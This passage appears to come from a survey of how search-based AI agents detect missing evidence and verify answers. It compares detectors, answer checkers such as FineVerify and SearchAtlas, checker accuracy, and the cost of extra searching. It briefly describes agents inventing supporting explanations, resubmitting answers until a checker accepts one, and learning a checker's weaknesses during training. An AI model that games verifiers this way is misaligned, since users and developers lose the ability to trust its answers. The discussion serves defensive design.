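| Relevance model, looser limit | 61.0% | 11.3% | 45.0% |
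| Language model that judges each passage | 71.0% | 34.3% | 57.0% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 97.3% |

(The second and third columns count questions on which the tool reported failure at least once.)

With a realistic detector, the benefit is much smaller. The language model detector caught the most failures, but it also raised false alarms on a third of the answerable questions. These false alarms lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions only from 28.0% to 27.0%, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 54.0% to 45.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 40.7% to 57.3%.

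Whether the detector is worth using depends on how often the evidence is missing. If it is missing for 10 questions in 100, Haiku with the detector would abstain correctly on about 1.7 more of them and give about 7.8 fewer correct answers on the other 90. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer, the detector improves results overall only when the evidence is missing for more than about a third of the questions. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is much worse than none would use the detector even when evidence is missing less often.

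Detection may also be harder outside this experiment. Chandradevan and colleagues removed whole Wikipedia articles, but on the live web a search might fail because a page is out of date or the question has a false premise.

### Checking the finished answer

A last option is to check the answer against the trajectory before the user sees it. For a multi-step question, the checker has to test every condition, or it will pass answers like "pigs" in the *Hafnia alvei* example.

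*FineVerify* (2026) splits the question into parts and checks each candidate answer against every part. The checker may use only retrieved documents, and must return "not found" if the evidence is weak or indirect. The agent's own explanation doesn't count as evidence, because an agent that invents an answer can also invent a convincing explanation for it.

*PANINI-DR* (2026) also checks intermediate answers, so it would ideally reject a wrong singer before the agent looked up a birthplace. Its checker tests whether the cited passages support the answer and whether they rule out plausible alternatives. If either test fails, the agent gets feedback and a limited number of further tries. In *Beyond Fluency*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should run similar checks at every step and abstain when too uncertain, but they report no experiments.

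The checker in *SearchAtlas* (2026) uses only the trajectory to predict whether an answer is correct. Its instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge. Without that rule, it might approve a lucky guess, such as "McComb", because the answer matched that knowledge. It separately records whether the evidence supports the answer.

Checkers make mistakes, and some make many more than others. *KnowGPO* (2026) compared language models' judgements with those of human annotators on whether the evidence so far met each condition of the question, using 200 trajectories. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the annotators on 94.7% of judgements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 74.6%. The weaker checkers tended to look at the latest result and miss evidence from earlier searches.

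Small error rates compound when a question has several conditions. If errors were independent, DeepSeek would judge all five conditions of a question correctly 76% of the time (0.947⁵), and Gemini only 23% of the time (0.746⁵).

An imperfect checker can still be useful. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 60 have support and 40 do not, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It passes 54 supported answers and 4 unsupported ones, so the share without support falls from 40% to about 7%, but it also rejects six supported answers. If the checker is right only 75% of the time, it passes 45 supported answers and 10 unsupported ones, so 18% of the answers the user sees still have no support.

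Retries make these checks less effective. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported answers, an agent that submits three different ones has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of having one accepted. Developers can limit this risk by allowing few retries and having the agent abstain when they run out.

Unlike a faithfulness reward, a checker used only after training gives the agent no chance to learn the checker's weaknesses. That advantage disappears if developers later use the same checker to train the agent.

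### Extra searching and false sources

The checks vary greatly in how much computation they need. A detector based on search scores adds almost no delay, and each ReSeek verdict is a single word. FALCA is at the other extreme. Dou and colleagues report that their trained agent averaged about 80 turns, 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens. They don't give matching figures for the agent without the Falsifier, so it is unclear how much the Falsifier adds. A fair test would let an ordinary agent use the same number of tokens for more searching.

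Most of these checks, including VERITAS, also can't detect a false source, such as the fan page that gives Spears's birthplace as Kentwood. Proof-of-Use could even make this problem worse. When it inserts an invented passage that looks relevant, it rewards the agent for finding the passage more helpful, without checking whether the passage is true.

A Falsifier has a better chance, because it looks for evidence against the answer and might find a biography that names McComb. One version of FineVerify's checker also runs its own web searches. But both work only if the search tool returns a page that contradicts the false one. If every result repeats the same error, as in the experiment with rewritten search results, a second search will seem to confirm it.
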